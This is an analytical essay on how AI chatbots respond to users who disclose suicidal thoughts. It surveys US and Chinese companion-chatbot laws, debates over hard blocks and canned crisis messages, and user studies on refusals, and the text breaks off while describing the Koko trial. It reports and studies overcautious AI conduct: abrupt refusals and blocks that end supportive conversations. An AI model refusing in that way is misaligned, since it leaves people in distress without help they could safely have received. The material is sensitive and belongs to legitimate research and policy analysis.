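Operators must publish details of their protocol on their website. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and the protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. It must also describe protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user".

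Read literally, that last phrase suggests that a chatbot should not discuss suicidal thoughts at all, which would rule out asking "Are you in danger right now?" The phrase appears only in the list of things to report, and nothing in the law directly bans a supportive reply. Still, a cautious legal department could easily treat the canned message as the safe choice.

The number of referrals is hard to interpret on its own. If the imagined filter in the previous section triggered one notice per flag, the company would report 11,410 referrals per million users, most of them for people not at risk. A company whose filter raised more false alarms would report a higher number and might look more diligent. An earlier version of the bill would have helped. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and to submit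 to regular outside audits. The final law has neither requirement.

SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, as Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### New York and the other states

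New York's first companion law took effect slightly earlier, on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer users to a crisis service when they detect them (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). Users have no right to sue under the law (Manatt, *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*).

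By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. Only Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Congress has done little to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), so the legal requirements for what a user sees depend largely on the state.

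The table compares four American laws with China's. The entries for Oregon and Washington follow Gluck's comparison.

| Law | In force | What the company must do at first | What it must do if the danger continues or is severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first companion law | November 2025 | Refer the user to a crisis service | Not specified |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Refer the user to a crisis service | Not specified |
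| China, companion rules | July 2026 | Offer calming content and encourage the user to seek help | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Give contact details and a link for 988, or a youth line for under-25s | Provide "additional intervention", which the law does not define |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Refer the user to a crisis service, including for eating disorders | Not specified |

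Washington defines self-harm as deliberate self-injury with or without the intent to die, so people who injure themselves only to cope must also get a crisis referral.

New York's second law, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, instead bans a list of chatbot features from 1 January 2027 unless the company has established that the user is an adult. The list in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) includes outputs that promote suicide, encourage secrecy or discourage a child from seeking help from a professional or an appropriate adult. Few people on either side of this argument would object to those bans.

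Two other items on the list may make it harder to help. One bars the chatbot from using anything it learned about a user's mental health more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. A chatbot could not ask a fifteen-year-old in the morning about something they said the night before. This ban seems to conflict with OpenAI's notes on earlier signs of risk and with the follow-up messages that the Jed Foundation recommends sending 24 to 72 hours after a crisis. The other item bars unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. Asking "Are you safe?" straight after a disclosure should be allowed, but asking again once the teenager has changed the subject might not be. The attorney general can issue regulations, which could settle both points. Gluck told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined.

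### What the laws leave to the company

A hard block with no crisis number would break the California and New York rules on companion chatbots. Neither state prescribes the wording of the notice, so companies otherwise have a great deal of freedom. A blunt line of text with a phone number would apparently comply, as would a safe completion that mentions 988 in its third sentence.

The laws leave timing just as open. New York requires the referral "upon detection", and California requires it if the user expresses suicidal thoughts. Neither law specifies whether the notice should replace the chatbot's reply or appear beside it, or whether one notice covers the whole conversation. A banner like the one on Claude.ai, for example, does not reappear for about two hours. If the person says something more alarming after 40 minutes, it is unclear whether the first notice still meets the requirement.

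The largest gap comes after the referral. Nepal and colleagues observe that current laws do not specify how a chatbot should respond when someone refuses the help it suggests. Oregon's law will come closest, because it requires companies to use clinical best practices in deciding what to do for a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. But it does not specify whether that means giving a different reply or handing the user over to a person. In most states, a company could therefore comply by showing the helpline number once and then either ending the chat or letting it continue for hours.

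### Handing the problem back

Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor and Brown University professor who co-wrote a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, objects to chatbots that give a referral and do nothing more. In an Associated Press report carried by The Standard, he said chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" and summed up their message as "You should call the suicide hotline. Seeya."

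The person must then find the energy to make the call and explain everything again to a stranger, when, by Whiteside's account, they can barely think beyond escape. This objection seems right against the weaker version of the view. But Mehrotra compares the chatbot with a doctor, who has a duty to intervene if a patient is at high risk, and complains that the chatbot has no such duty. He is not asking for it to take over the care, so his complaint is closer to an argument for a hand-over than to one against stopping.

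Whiteside and the Jed Foundation would answer him by making the hand-over easier. The foundation suggests cards that connect a young person to a parent, a counsellor or 988 with one tap. Whiteside thinks chatbot companies should help fund crisis services so that enough people are available to take direct transfers. In August 2025 OpenAI was considering one-click access to emergency services and a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT.

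Even a one-tap transfer needs the person to agree, and many will not. Courses that teach ordinary people to help someone in a suicidal crisis emphasize finding out what is stopping the person from seeking help, such as the cost, a bad experience last time, or fear of what a parent will say. When the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested urged outside help after a refusal, they asked about such obstacles in only 173 of 8,818 replies (2 per cent).

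A canned message cannot follow up on the person's answer. If the person says no, a system that has stopped talking can either repeat the number or bring in someone they have not asked for.

### Privacy, parents and the police

Bringing in another person against the user's wishes can also be dangerous. Whiteside told Frances that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear judgement or losing control of their choices. If users learn that a chatbot may report what they write, some will stop writing it. Jeremy Daum, a scholar whom Singer and Sheehan cite, raised a related objection to China's draft, saying that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse.

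Involving the police is the hardest case. In the United States, a call to emergency services about a suicidal person can bring police officers to the door. In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy, though it might refer an imminent threat to someone else. Two months later, it promised to share only what "parents or emergency responders" need, which allows for outside intervention when the user is a teenager.

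People who want human help for the user disagree about compulsion. A coalition of clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience, to which Whiteside belongs, wrote to OpenAI and other companies asking them to consistently redirect users to trusted people and crisis lines. It also urged them to avoid "carceral responses", a term that usually covers police involvement and forced detention. Mehrotra is more willing to accept compulsion. Doctors can restrict a patient's liberty to keep them safe, and he called this "something that we as a society have decided is OK". However, a reviewer at a chatbot company has only a transcript to go on, whereas a doctor who restricts a patient's liberty has usually met the patient and works under rules about when it is allowed.

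Alerts to parents raise a different problem, because for some teenagers home is the source of the danger. The Jed Foundation wants chatbots to encourage young people to confide in parents and other trusted adults, but to help them reach a different adult when home is unsafe. It mentions teenagers who fear being outed as gay or transgender. A legal duty to alert parents needs some provision for these cases, because otherwise some teenagers will be harmed as a result of being honest with a chatbot.

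Trusted Contact avoids much of this, since the user chooses the person in advance and gets a warning before any alert. It still reduces the user's privacy, because someone has to review each case, including false alarms. It also works only for people who set it up while they were well enough to think about it and had someone to name. A person with nobody to name will still get the helpline number.

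## The case for continuing the conversation within limits

Someone who has no trusted contact and has already turned down a helpline may have nobody but the chatbot to talk to that night. People who want the conversation to continue accept the ban on suicide methods and encouragement that Whiteside and the Jed Foundation ask for. They want the chatbot to leave out dangerous content but keep talking, and to keep looking for a way to connect the person with human help.

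Whiteside would agree with much of this, since her hard stop keeps the chatbot talking while it connects the person to 988. But if the person declines, the hard-stop side would repeat the number or bring somebody in, while the other side would continue the conversation.

### What a person loses when the chatbot stops

Someone who gets past the fear of judgement that Whiteside describes and types the words will notice the reaction, and a bare refusal can look like the judgement they expected. In *Refusal-only safety may push acute-risk users into private escalation*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the writer describes what a distressed user may learn from repeated prohibitions and template replies: "I cannot talk about this here." The person may then continue alone, while the chat log appears to show a harmful conversation that ended safely. The post offers reasoning and no data, but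 it identifies a real blind spot, because a company sees nothing after the user closes the app. (Someone replied that a developers' forum was the wrong place for the subject, and the writer apologised.)

Most of what the person needs is safe to give. The invented message from earlier, about months of hopelessness, contains one dangerous request. A chatbot could refuse that request and still listen to what those months were like, ask whether the person is safe tonight, help them word a text to a sister, or explain what happens on a call to 988. A hard block withholds all of this help along with the dangerous information, and a canned message restores only the phone number.

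Continuing also lets the chatbot ask whether someone has a plan, which is the only way it can find out. A person who refuses a helpline at first may accept one later, after explaining what went wrong the last time they called. This argument is weaker against a canned message that leaves the text box open, because the person can still reply. The loss then depends on how many people stop writing when they see the message.

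When a filter wrongly flags someone who is not at risk, a supportive reply that still helps with their novel or nursing essay inconveniences them very little. A company that continues the conversation can therefore use a more sensitive filter, which misses fewer people in danger.

### Ni and Yang's account of the harm

The most developed version of this view comes from Yang Ni, who founded Symbiotic Future AI, a Shanghai organisation that explores how people interact with AI, and Tong Yang, a counselling researcher at the University of Rochester. Their 2025 paper, *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, introduces the term Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm for the psychological harm that results when a chatbot's safety rules abruptly end an emotionally charged conversation, especially with no transition. They call the harm secondary because the protective measure causes it, much as a medical treatment can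 injure a patient. The person may feel confused, ashamed, helpless or abandoned, and may be put off seeking help later, including from people.

The main example is an anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social network. The user felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automatic safety warning interrupted the conversation and left them distressed and disoriented. One post can show that someone reacts this way, but not how often people do.

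Ni and Yang explain the reaction using attachment theory, which began as an account of the bond between infants and their carers and now also covers adult relationships, including therapy. People tell a chatbot painful things, receive warm replies and come to feel safe with it. They may also start to believe it cares about them. A block then removes the warmth just when they feel most exposed. Ni and Yang expect this to be worst for people with a history of rejection, trauma or depression, because a sudden withdrawal can revive old insecurities.

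Ni and Yang also draw on research into the working bond between therapist and client. Therapists call a break in that bond a rupture. It shows up as tension, mistrust or stalled progress, and therapists have techniques for repairing it, such as admitting their own part in the problem. Ni and Yang want designers to treat an abrupt refusal as a rupture, and so as a design failure.

They criticize canned messages as well as hard blocks, since one of their examples of an abrupt refusal is "If you are in crisis, please call 988." They also write that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use refusal protocols that end the dialogue and redirect the user, but on Claude.ai the model keeps replying beside the crisis banner.

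### The Compassionate Completion Standard

Ni and Yang's remedy is a ten-step sequence they call the Compassionate Completion Standard. It begins before any crisis, as soon as the system detects that someone wants emotional support.

| Step | What the chatbot would say |
|---|---|
| Explain the safety rules in advance | It is an AI with safety rules, and if they reach a sensitive topic it will explain what is happening. |
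| Flag the risk internally without stopping | "I can tell this matters to you. Let's slow down for a moment" |
| Acknowledge the feeling | "It makes sense that you'd feel overwhelmed after all you've been through." |
| Explain the limit in plain language | Some of its safety rules might limit this topic. How does that feel to hear? |
| Offer two to four safe options | Would they like to try a grounding exercise, draft a message to someone they trust or plan a call to a helpline? "What might make reaching out feel easier?" |
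| Match the person's intensity in a steady tone | "Let's take this step together within what's safe for both of us." |
| Take responsibility for the limit | "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." |
| Plan the next step together | They could plan what the person will say when they reach out, or keep practising grounding in the chat. |
| Check that the person agrees | "Does this plan work for you right now?" |
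| Sum up and leave a way back | "When you come back, we can keep building on what's working for you." |

Several of these lines would improve on current screens. In the seventh step, a person whose answer has vanished reads that the fault isn't theirs. The chatbots tested by Nepal and colleagues almost never asked questions like the one about what would make reaching out easier.

However, the sample lines don't include a question about whether the person is in danger now. If each step after detection took one reply, the AI would not mention the helpline until the fourth, and a person in acute crisis might have left by then. A company that followed the sequence literally might also break New York's companion law, which requires a referral upon detection.

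Ni and Yang present the Standard as a design hypothesis and have no trial data for it. They call for randomised trials, which would have to separate the harm caused by how a refusal is delivered from the distress the person already felt. They also want to test whether the compassionate steps create new danger by prolonging high-risk conversations. Ni declares his role at Symbiotic Future AI as a possible conflict of interest, and the paper promotes no product.

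### Whether a block resembles a therapist leaving

Under professional ethics, a therapist who suddenly ends treatment without a transition has abandoned the client. Ni and Yang compare an abrupt block to this, though they accept that a chatbot and its user have no true therapeutic relationship. The two share no goals, the user has not given informed consent, and the chatbot has no professional accountability.

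This concession matters because a therapist who abandons a client breaches duties they took on, which is part of why abandonment is wrong. The comparison therefore can't show that a block is wrong in the same way, but it can still support the claim that a block hurts, since people can feel rejected by something that had no duty to them.

A block is also usually a smaller loss than a therapist ending treatment, because it stops only one answer and the person can often type again a moment later. The two are more alike when an app leaves the triggering message in the history, so that every later reply fails too, or when a company closes the account. Someone who writes about wanting to die the first time they open a chatbot has no bond with it to break, so the attachment reasoning applies mainly to people who have confided in the same chatbot over time. For everyone else, the case for continuing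 the conversation rests on the simpler point about disclosure.

Ni and Yang are more convincing when they compare a block with a clinician who restricts a patient during a crisis. They argue that the clinician's restriction is not abandonment because the clinician acts to keep the patient physically safe and maintains the relationship. A chatbot can explain its limits with some warmth, but it can't take anyone to hospital. Even if every step of the Standard goes well, the person still has to make the phone call. Mehrotra made the same complaint about referrals.

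### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

Both companies have publicly adopted a form of this view. OpenAI believes ChatGPT can offer "a supportive space for people to process what they're feeling" and guide them to friends, family or a professional when appropriate. It trains the model to refuse an ordinary-looking request when earlier messages suggest the request may be part of a suicidal crisis, and then to calm the situation and steer the person towards support. It also wants the model not to overreact in ordinary conversations.

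Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values in the October 2026 *Model Spec*. To minimise harm, the model should respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. Together, these two values favour a safe completion over a hard block. The boundaries can rule out providing a method, but a model that only refuses to help someone in despair does not attend to their circumstances, and its refusal also has foreseeable consequences.

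Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that is relevant to people in crisis, although OpenAI's example is a user about to send an angry email. According to the passage, the model should consider how the user might respond to "an opportunity to think more deliberately" and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. In a suicidal crisis, what someone asks for tonight may be the opposite of what they would want in a few days. The passage therefore supports slowing the person down and talking with them. It offers less guidance on whether to alert someone else against the person's wishes.

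Mowshowitz finds the new document similar in substance to the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they do little to prepare the model for hard cases. How long to keep talking after someone refuses a helpline is a hard case. He also regrets that OpenAI cut back its guidance on kindness and loving humanity when it retired most of its style rules.

The document's highest-level commitments, its "red-line" principles, did not change. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) promised that people using its own products would have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". A crisis number surely counts as such information, so a ChatGPT response that only refused a suicidal person would fall short of that promise. OpenAI only encourages outside developers to follow this principle, so an app built on the same model may offer less.

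OpenAI asks for extra care with teenagers around self-harm and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. All of this describes what the company intends. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

Anthropic's arrangement on Claude.ai avoids the worst delay in Ni and Yang's sequence. The banner can give the crisis number at once, in wording the company chose in advance, and the model can respond to what the person wrote. Each system can also make up for the other's failures, as Ash's model did for its filter. But because the banner and the reply come from separate systems, they may not fit together. A person who reads "I'd like to hear more" next to a notice about calling a helpline might wonder whether to keep writing or call.

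### When crisis messages intrude

Some users object to the notice even when the conversation continues. *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, another post on OpenAI's forum, says that automatic hotline prompts interrupt clearly autobiographical conversations that are not requests for help, and that each prompt makes the writer angrier and more distressed. The post asks for softer replies, a way to report mistakes, and a switch to turn the prompts off.

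One complaint can't show how many people feel this way, but it is consistent with the math on false alarms. Somebody who often writes about a painful past will trigger far more notices than most users. But a person describing an old suicide attempt may also be considering another. Letting users turn the notices off would be hard to reconcile with the California and New York laws, and those who did so would not see the crisis line number when they needed it.

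One gentler fix is Claude's two-hour gap between banners. A model could also ask once whether the thoughts are past or current, then accept the answer unless something changes. A canned message can't do that, so the complaint is partly an argument for continuing the conversation.

### Whether the chatbot would replace people

The main objection to continuing is that a person who finds comfort in a chatbot every night may never tell a friend or a doctor, and the crisis can become a routine that nobody else knows about. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots that soon stopped suggesting outside help were more likely to present themselves as the person's support, which makes this worry more concrete.

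Some of Ni and Yang's wording adds to the risk. "Safe for both of us" implies that the chatbot could get hurt. The last step invites the person back to the chatbot. The planning step lets them practise grounding in the chat instead of contacting anyone, and someone who dreads the phone call will probably choose the grounding exercise.

People who favour continuing reply that firm limits, honesty about being an AI and repeated offers of human help can prevent this. Ni and Yang want the chatbot to explain its role early, and the law to give users a "Right to Know" that its empathy is simulated and can be unreliable. In October 2025 OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the *Model Spec* in August 2026.

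Honesty alone probably won't be enough. Ni and Yang's theory assumes that people can form bonds with chatbots they know to be machines, so reminding them of the fact may not weaken the bond much. Repeating the same offer is also a problem, because the forum user was so upset by a number that kept appearing. Changing the offer each time would be better. A chatbot could ask what makes the call difficult, help draft a text to a friend and later ask whether the person sent it. A company that took this approach seriously would measure success by how many people reached someone rather than how many returned to the chat.

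### What would have to be true

For continuing to be the better policy overall, most of the following would have to hold:

- Abrupt refusals harm people beyond the distress they already felt, and a better-worded refusal reduces that harm.
- People who get a continuing reply reach human help at least as often as people who get a crisis notice or a hand-over.
- The model keeps to its limits however long the conversation runs and however unclear the danger is. Transluce, a research organisation that simulated more than 50,000 conversations, reported in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with role play and creative writing about suicide.
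- Longer conversations do not make people more dependent on the chatbot or keep them in a dangerous state of mind.
- Continuing beats the best version of stopping, such as a one-tap transfer to a counsellor, and not just an empty speech bubble.

Continuing the conversation is justified only if the limits are reliable, because a single reply that supplies a suicide method could lead to a death. With reliable limits, the case could still hold even if refusals turned out to do little harm, provided that continuing led more people to get help.

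## What being refused does to people in distress

The first condition on that list is that an abrupt refusal harms people beyond the distress they already felt. This is hard to test, and Ni and Yang base their hypothesis on theory and a single post. Tang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They asked users about their experiences of refusals and asked mental health professionals what they thought of the refusals.

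### Ratings near the midpoint

In August 2025, Tang and colleagues surveyed 53 people in the United States. Thirty-two used chatbots for mental health support, and 21 were professionals, from psychiatrists to peer support workers. Only 13 of the users had been refused while looking for support, so the researchers also gave everyone written scenarios. Participants rated the effect of each refusal from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither.

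Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64. Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for the first minutes and hours after a refusal and 4.07 for the days, weeks or months that followed. Taken at face value, these averages mean that people expected a refusal to do slight harm at first and neither harm nor good later.

The gap of 0.43 between professionals and users may be chance, because it is smaller than its standard error of about 0.5 if each person counts as one rating. Ratings also varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.70 and 1.92 on a seven-point scale, so some people must have rated refusals as clearly harmful and others as clearly helpful. Part of that variation comes from the scenarios, which ranged from crisis and trauma to a chatbot declining to be someone's romantic partner.

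The scenarios also came largely from complaints. The researchers searched mental health forums on Reddit and news reports for terms such as "refuse", "guardrails" and "stopped working". They got 2,791 results, kept 18 and condensed those into seven scenarios. As they acknowledge, people seldom post about a refusal that went well. One would expect low scores from such material, but the scores were near the middle. This counts somewhat against the idea that refusals usually do serious harm, though reading about a stranger's refusal is a weak substitute for being refused while in distress.

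### The five phases of a refusal

Tang and colleagues then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They found that a refusal can go wrong in any of its five phases.

| Phase | What users described | What participants asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations beforehand | A man who had come to see ChatGPT as a friend was furious that it would "limit our conversation". | A short explanation at the start of what the chatbot can't do. One therapist wanted warning signs like those on a medicine label. |
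| The trigger | A man over 65 remarked that alcohol now made him tired, and the chatbot told him to speak to a doctor. | A question about what the person means before any refusal. For suicidal thoughts, graded questions about plan, intent and means. |
| The wording | A woman felt shame on reading "I can't talk about that". | Wording that blames the system's limits, and a "listening mode" in which the person can keep writing. |
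| The referral | The older man found the advice infantilising. A disabled woman objected to suggestions such as taking a walk. | Local services, and a choice, for instance between a phone line and a text line. |
| Afterwards | One woman moved to another company's chatbot. | A later check on whom the person had contacted, or a call back from a human service. |

Small changes in wording mattered to the users. One praised the companion app Replika for replacing a hard refusal with "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." Another suggested that the chatbot explain that it makes mistakes and doesn't want them to hurt the person. Ni and Yang's Standard includes a similar line about how the chatbot is designed.

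The professionals worried most about people who were already hopeless. One therapist expected such a person to conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me." A peer support specialist described clients who feel betrayed when a worker reports their suicidal intent. The worker can often repair the relationship afterwards, but the specialist doubted that a chatbot could. The specialist still thought a referral to human professionals was the safest default, and the professionals generally supported referrals.

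### When a hard refusal was easier to take

The woman who felt shame at hard refusals still preferred them to what she called soft refusals, in which the chatbot changes the subject inside what looks like a normal reply. She thought soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers, but regular users learn to spot the stock phrases and start to doubt the rest of the conversation. She said hard refusals are "easy to identify," so she at least knew that something she had written had triggered the system.

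Her complaint also applies to poorly written safe completions, because they are soft refusals. A model can avoid most of this problem if it tells the person plainly what it won't do and then keeps helping, but not if it only changes the subject.

The man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend became angry and sad when it stopped and told him to get help. He later thought it "did the right thing", and wished he had listened sooner. A researcher measuring his feelings would have recorded harm within the hour and a benefit months later. He also had help nearby, since he lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another man came to accept that the refusal was a safety measure, but "still felt like nobody could help me."

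These accounts come from only six users, and several of the refusals they described were unrelated to suicide. One involved an online quarrel, and another involved a prayer.

### Experiments on the wording of refusals

Larger experiments have covered milder subjects. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States put everyday questions to a chatbot, such as how vaccines work or which classic jokes have lasted. Each person imagined a harmless motive for some questions and a harmful one for others, then rated the replies. The table gives average scores out of 7, calculated from the study's regression results.

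| Reply | Frustration | Disturbance | Would use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.3 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Vague general answer with no mention of refusing | 3.4 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Refusal that offers a related topic | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Refusal with a reason | 4.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Bare refusal | 5.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

"Disturbance" meant feeling bothered, hurt or distressed, so that column is closest to the harm in dispute. A bare refusal nearly doubled the disturbance score compared with a full answer, but the score stayed below the scale's midpoint of 4. Giving a reason for the refusal lowered it by about 0.4. People reported much more annoyance than disturbance.

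It's unclear how far these results apply to a suicidal person. Someone who has just admitted to wanting to die has much more at stake than someone playing a role and asking about jokes, so the wording could matter more, or it could matter less if a person in acute crisis barely takes in the words. The ranking of the replies probably carries over better than the size of the differences between them, and a bare refusal ranked last on all three measures.

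Zheng and colleagues call the reply in the second row partial compliance and recommend it, but it differs from a safe completion because it is deliberately vague and never admits to holding anything back. It closely resembles the soft refusals that Tang and colleagues heard about. Each participant in the Zheng study saw it only once, so nobody had time to learn the pattern. Participants also liked full answers best when they were imagining a harmful motive, so their preferences can't decide which reply is right when a full answer could help someone die.

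People in distress may also meet several refusals in a row, as when an app leaves the message that triggered the filter in the conversation. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, gave 599 people 18 general-knowledge exchanges each, with no refusals, a few or many. Some refusals came with a reason, such as conflicting information. The reason made people more satisfied when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. So even a well-explained block may stop helping by the third time. (The reasons concerned gaps in knowledge, and a safety reason might work differently.)

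The participants were also more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, though they rated the invented answers as less accurate. A person who gets a refusal from one chatbot may therefore accept a worse answer from another.

Neither experiment included a reply that stopped or vanished half-way. For truncated streams, there is still little beyond individual accounts.

### What people at risk say they would prefer

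*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had thought about suicide in the past year. Participants ranked six possible replies to someone who tells a chatbot that they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to. The survey did not ask about refusals.

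The most popular option was to acknowledge the person and then show standard crisis resources. People preferred this to seeing the same resources immediately, which suggests that they want the resources but would like a human-sounding sentence first. They were divided on an immediate connection to a human, which 22 per cent ranked first and 25 per cent ranked last.

The researchers then compared three replies built around resources or a hand-over with three that kept the conversation going. People without recent suicidal thoughts ranked the resource replies 1.30 places higher on average. The difference was 0.54 among people with such thoughts and 0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. As a group, the people closest to danger had practically no preference, so they were not against crisis resources. One of the conversational replies also led to resources after a few questions about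 safety. Participants were ranking imagined replies, and the reply people prefer might not be the one most likely to keep them alive.

About 81 per cent of participants had received generic or repetitive replies, and those who got them more often also reported worse outcomes after their conversations, such as feeling more distressed or more alone. The correlation was 0.37 after the researchers adjusted for general distress, suicidal thoughts and how much people used AI. This bears on blocks because the canned messages people see are generic by design. But the survey can't show whether generic replies made people feel worse or whether people who were getting worse noticed them more.

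About 16 per cent of participants said AI was the only support they used for their mental health, and 70 per cent of those had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. If blocks seriously harm anyone, it is most likely to be these people.

### What five chatbots showed in 2024

Some of the screens that gave refusals a bad reputation were much worse than today's. For *The Goldilocks Zone*, Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues (2025) typed ten suicide-related searches into five AI tools, three times each, between February and May 2024. Some of the searches had been typed word for word by people who later went into hospital for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Two clinical psychologists read the 150 replies.

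| Tool (30 replies each) | Gave a crisis line | Supportive text | Policy-violation notice | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5, free | 0 | 29 | 17 | 5 |
| GPT-4, paid | 0 | 30 | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-4 for health institutions | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 7 | 26 | 0 | 1 |
| Google Gemini | 29 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The notice on OpenAI's tools began "This content may violate our content policy" and invited feedback to help the company's research. Based on the counts, at least 16 of the free ChatGPT's replies and 11 of GPT-4's must have shown it together with supportive text, and none of those replies gave a number to call. A person could read on the same screen that the chatbot was sorry they felt this way and that they might have broken a rule. This combination is very likely to produce the shame that Tang and colleagues describe.

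Gemini nearly always gave the 988 line, but it seldom added a kind word and never asked a question. The GPT-4 version for health institutions answered one search with only "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Only Copilot returned harmful material, in eight replies, mostly through its links. Across all five tools, only six replies contained anything from established suicide prevention methods, such as making a safety plan.

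These counts are from early 2024, and companies have since changed both their models and their crisis messages. The counts also cover only the text on the screen, as Van Meter and colleagues did not study how anyone in distress reacted to it.

### Whether asking about suicide is dangerous

A company might end the conversation out of fear that talking about suicide could plant or strengthen the idea. Many clinicians share that fear, according to *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a 2015 survey in which 65 per cent of research ethics committee members worried that suicide studies might increase participants' risk.

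The same review concludes that the evidence suggests the opposite, and that discussing suicide with patients often reduces their distress and suicidal thoughts. In one small study it cites, 17 of 20 people with bipolar disorder said that talking about suicide did not distress them. *Predicting short-term suicide risk* also finds no reason to believe that appropriate questions raise the risk of suicide.

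A chatbot therefore doesn't need to avoid asking "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" for fear of causing the thought. This removes one argument for a hard block, but it doesn't show that a hard block does harm, because failing to ask is not the same as causing injury.

It also doesn't show that a chatbot's question would bring the relief that a clinician's can. *Predicting short-term suicide risk* describes a patient, gradual conversation with someone who knows the whole clinical picture, and warns against a yes-or-no interrogation, which a chatbot could easily slip into. Even for human professionals, *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts* (McCabe, Garside and colleagues, 2016) found little evidence on how to ask and respond in a way that reduces the person's distress, though it found plenty on what to assess.

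In a British inquiry, most people who died by suicide had been judged "low risk" at their last contact with mental health services. So a chatbot should still give the crisis number when someone says they are safe. The clinical evidence concerns asking people about suicide, and it doesn't support a chatbot agreeing with someone's despair for three hours.

### What would settle the dispute

It is fairly well established that people dislike a bare refusal more than one with a reason or an alternative, and that some people looking for support have felt ashamed, angry or abandoned after a refusal. It is plausible but unproven that refusals deepen a suicidal crisis or put people off seeking help later. The interviews fit Ni and Yang's account, but they fit equally well with a milder one in which the refusal upsets people for a while and then prompts some of them to seek help.

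Researchers can't decide between the two from chat logs, because the logs end when the person stops typing. They would need a randomized trial with people who had really disclosed suicidal thoughts and then had a response blocked. Each person would see either a curt message or a supportive one, with the same crisis number in both and the same dangerous content left out. Researchers would then ask about distress and suicidal thoughts within the hour and again some days later, and whether the person had talked to anyone.

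If the curt message left people worse off days later, or fewer of them had reached another person, the refusal did lasting harm. If the groups differed only in the first hour, the refusal caused brief upset, which is still worth avoiding but would rarely outweigh a real gain in safety. People who never answer the follow-up questions would make the results harder to interpret, since they might include those whom the message hurt most.

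## Do crisis-line messages and hand-overs lead people to help?

A crisis-line number shown in place of an answer helps only if the person understands the message, the number is right for where they live, they get in touch, and the contact does them some good. If 70 per cent of the people who reached each step got through it, about 24 per cent would get through all four. Under most of the state laws that require a referral, a company complies once it shows the number.

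There is little direct evidence on whether chatbot referrals lead people to help. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend (*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, 2026). All four researchers work for Crisis Text Line, an American service that counsels people by text message. They cite one interview study of adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing.

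Apps, search engines and helpline websites have shown people crisis numbers for much longer, and researchers have run experiments on some of them.

### The Koko trial

Koko is an online network where people post short descriptions of what is troubling them and other users help them see it differently. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports an experiment on all 39,450 people who joined in August and September 2017. Koko randomly assigned them to one of two versions of the app as they signed up.

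A classifier then scanned each post for signs that someone might be in serious and immediate physical danger. If it was less than 95 per cent confident, three trained moderators decided, in under 90 seconds on average. The system flagged 1,580 people, of whom 775 had the experimental version and 805 the ordinary one.

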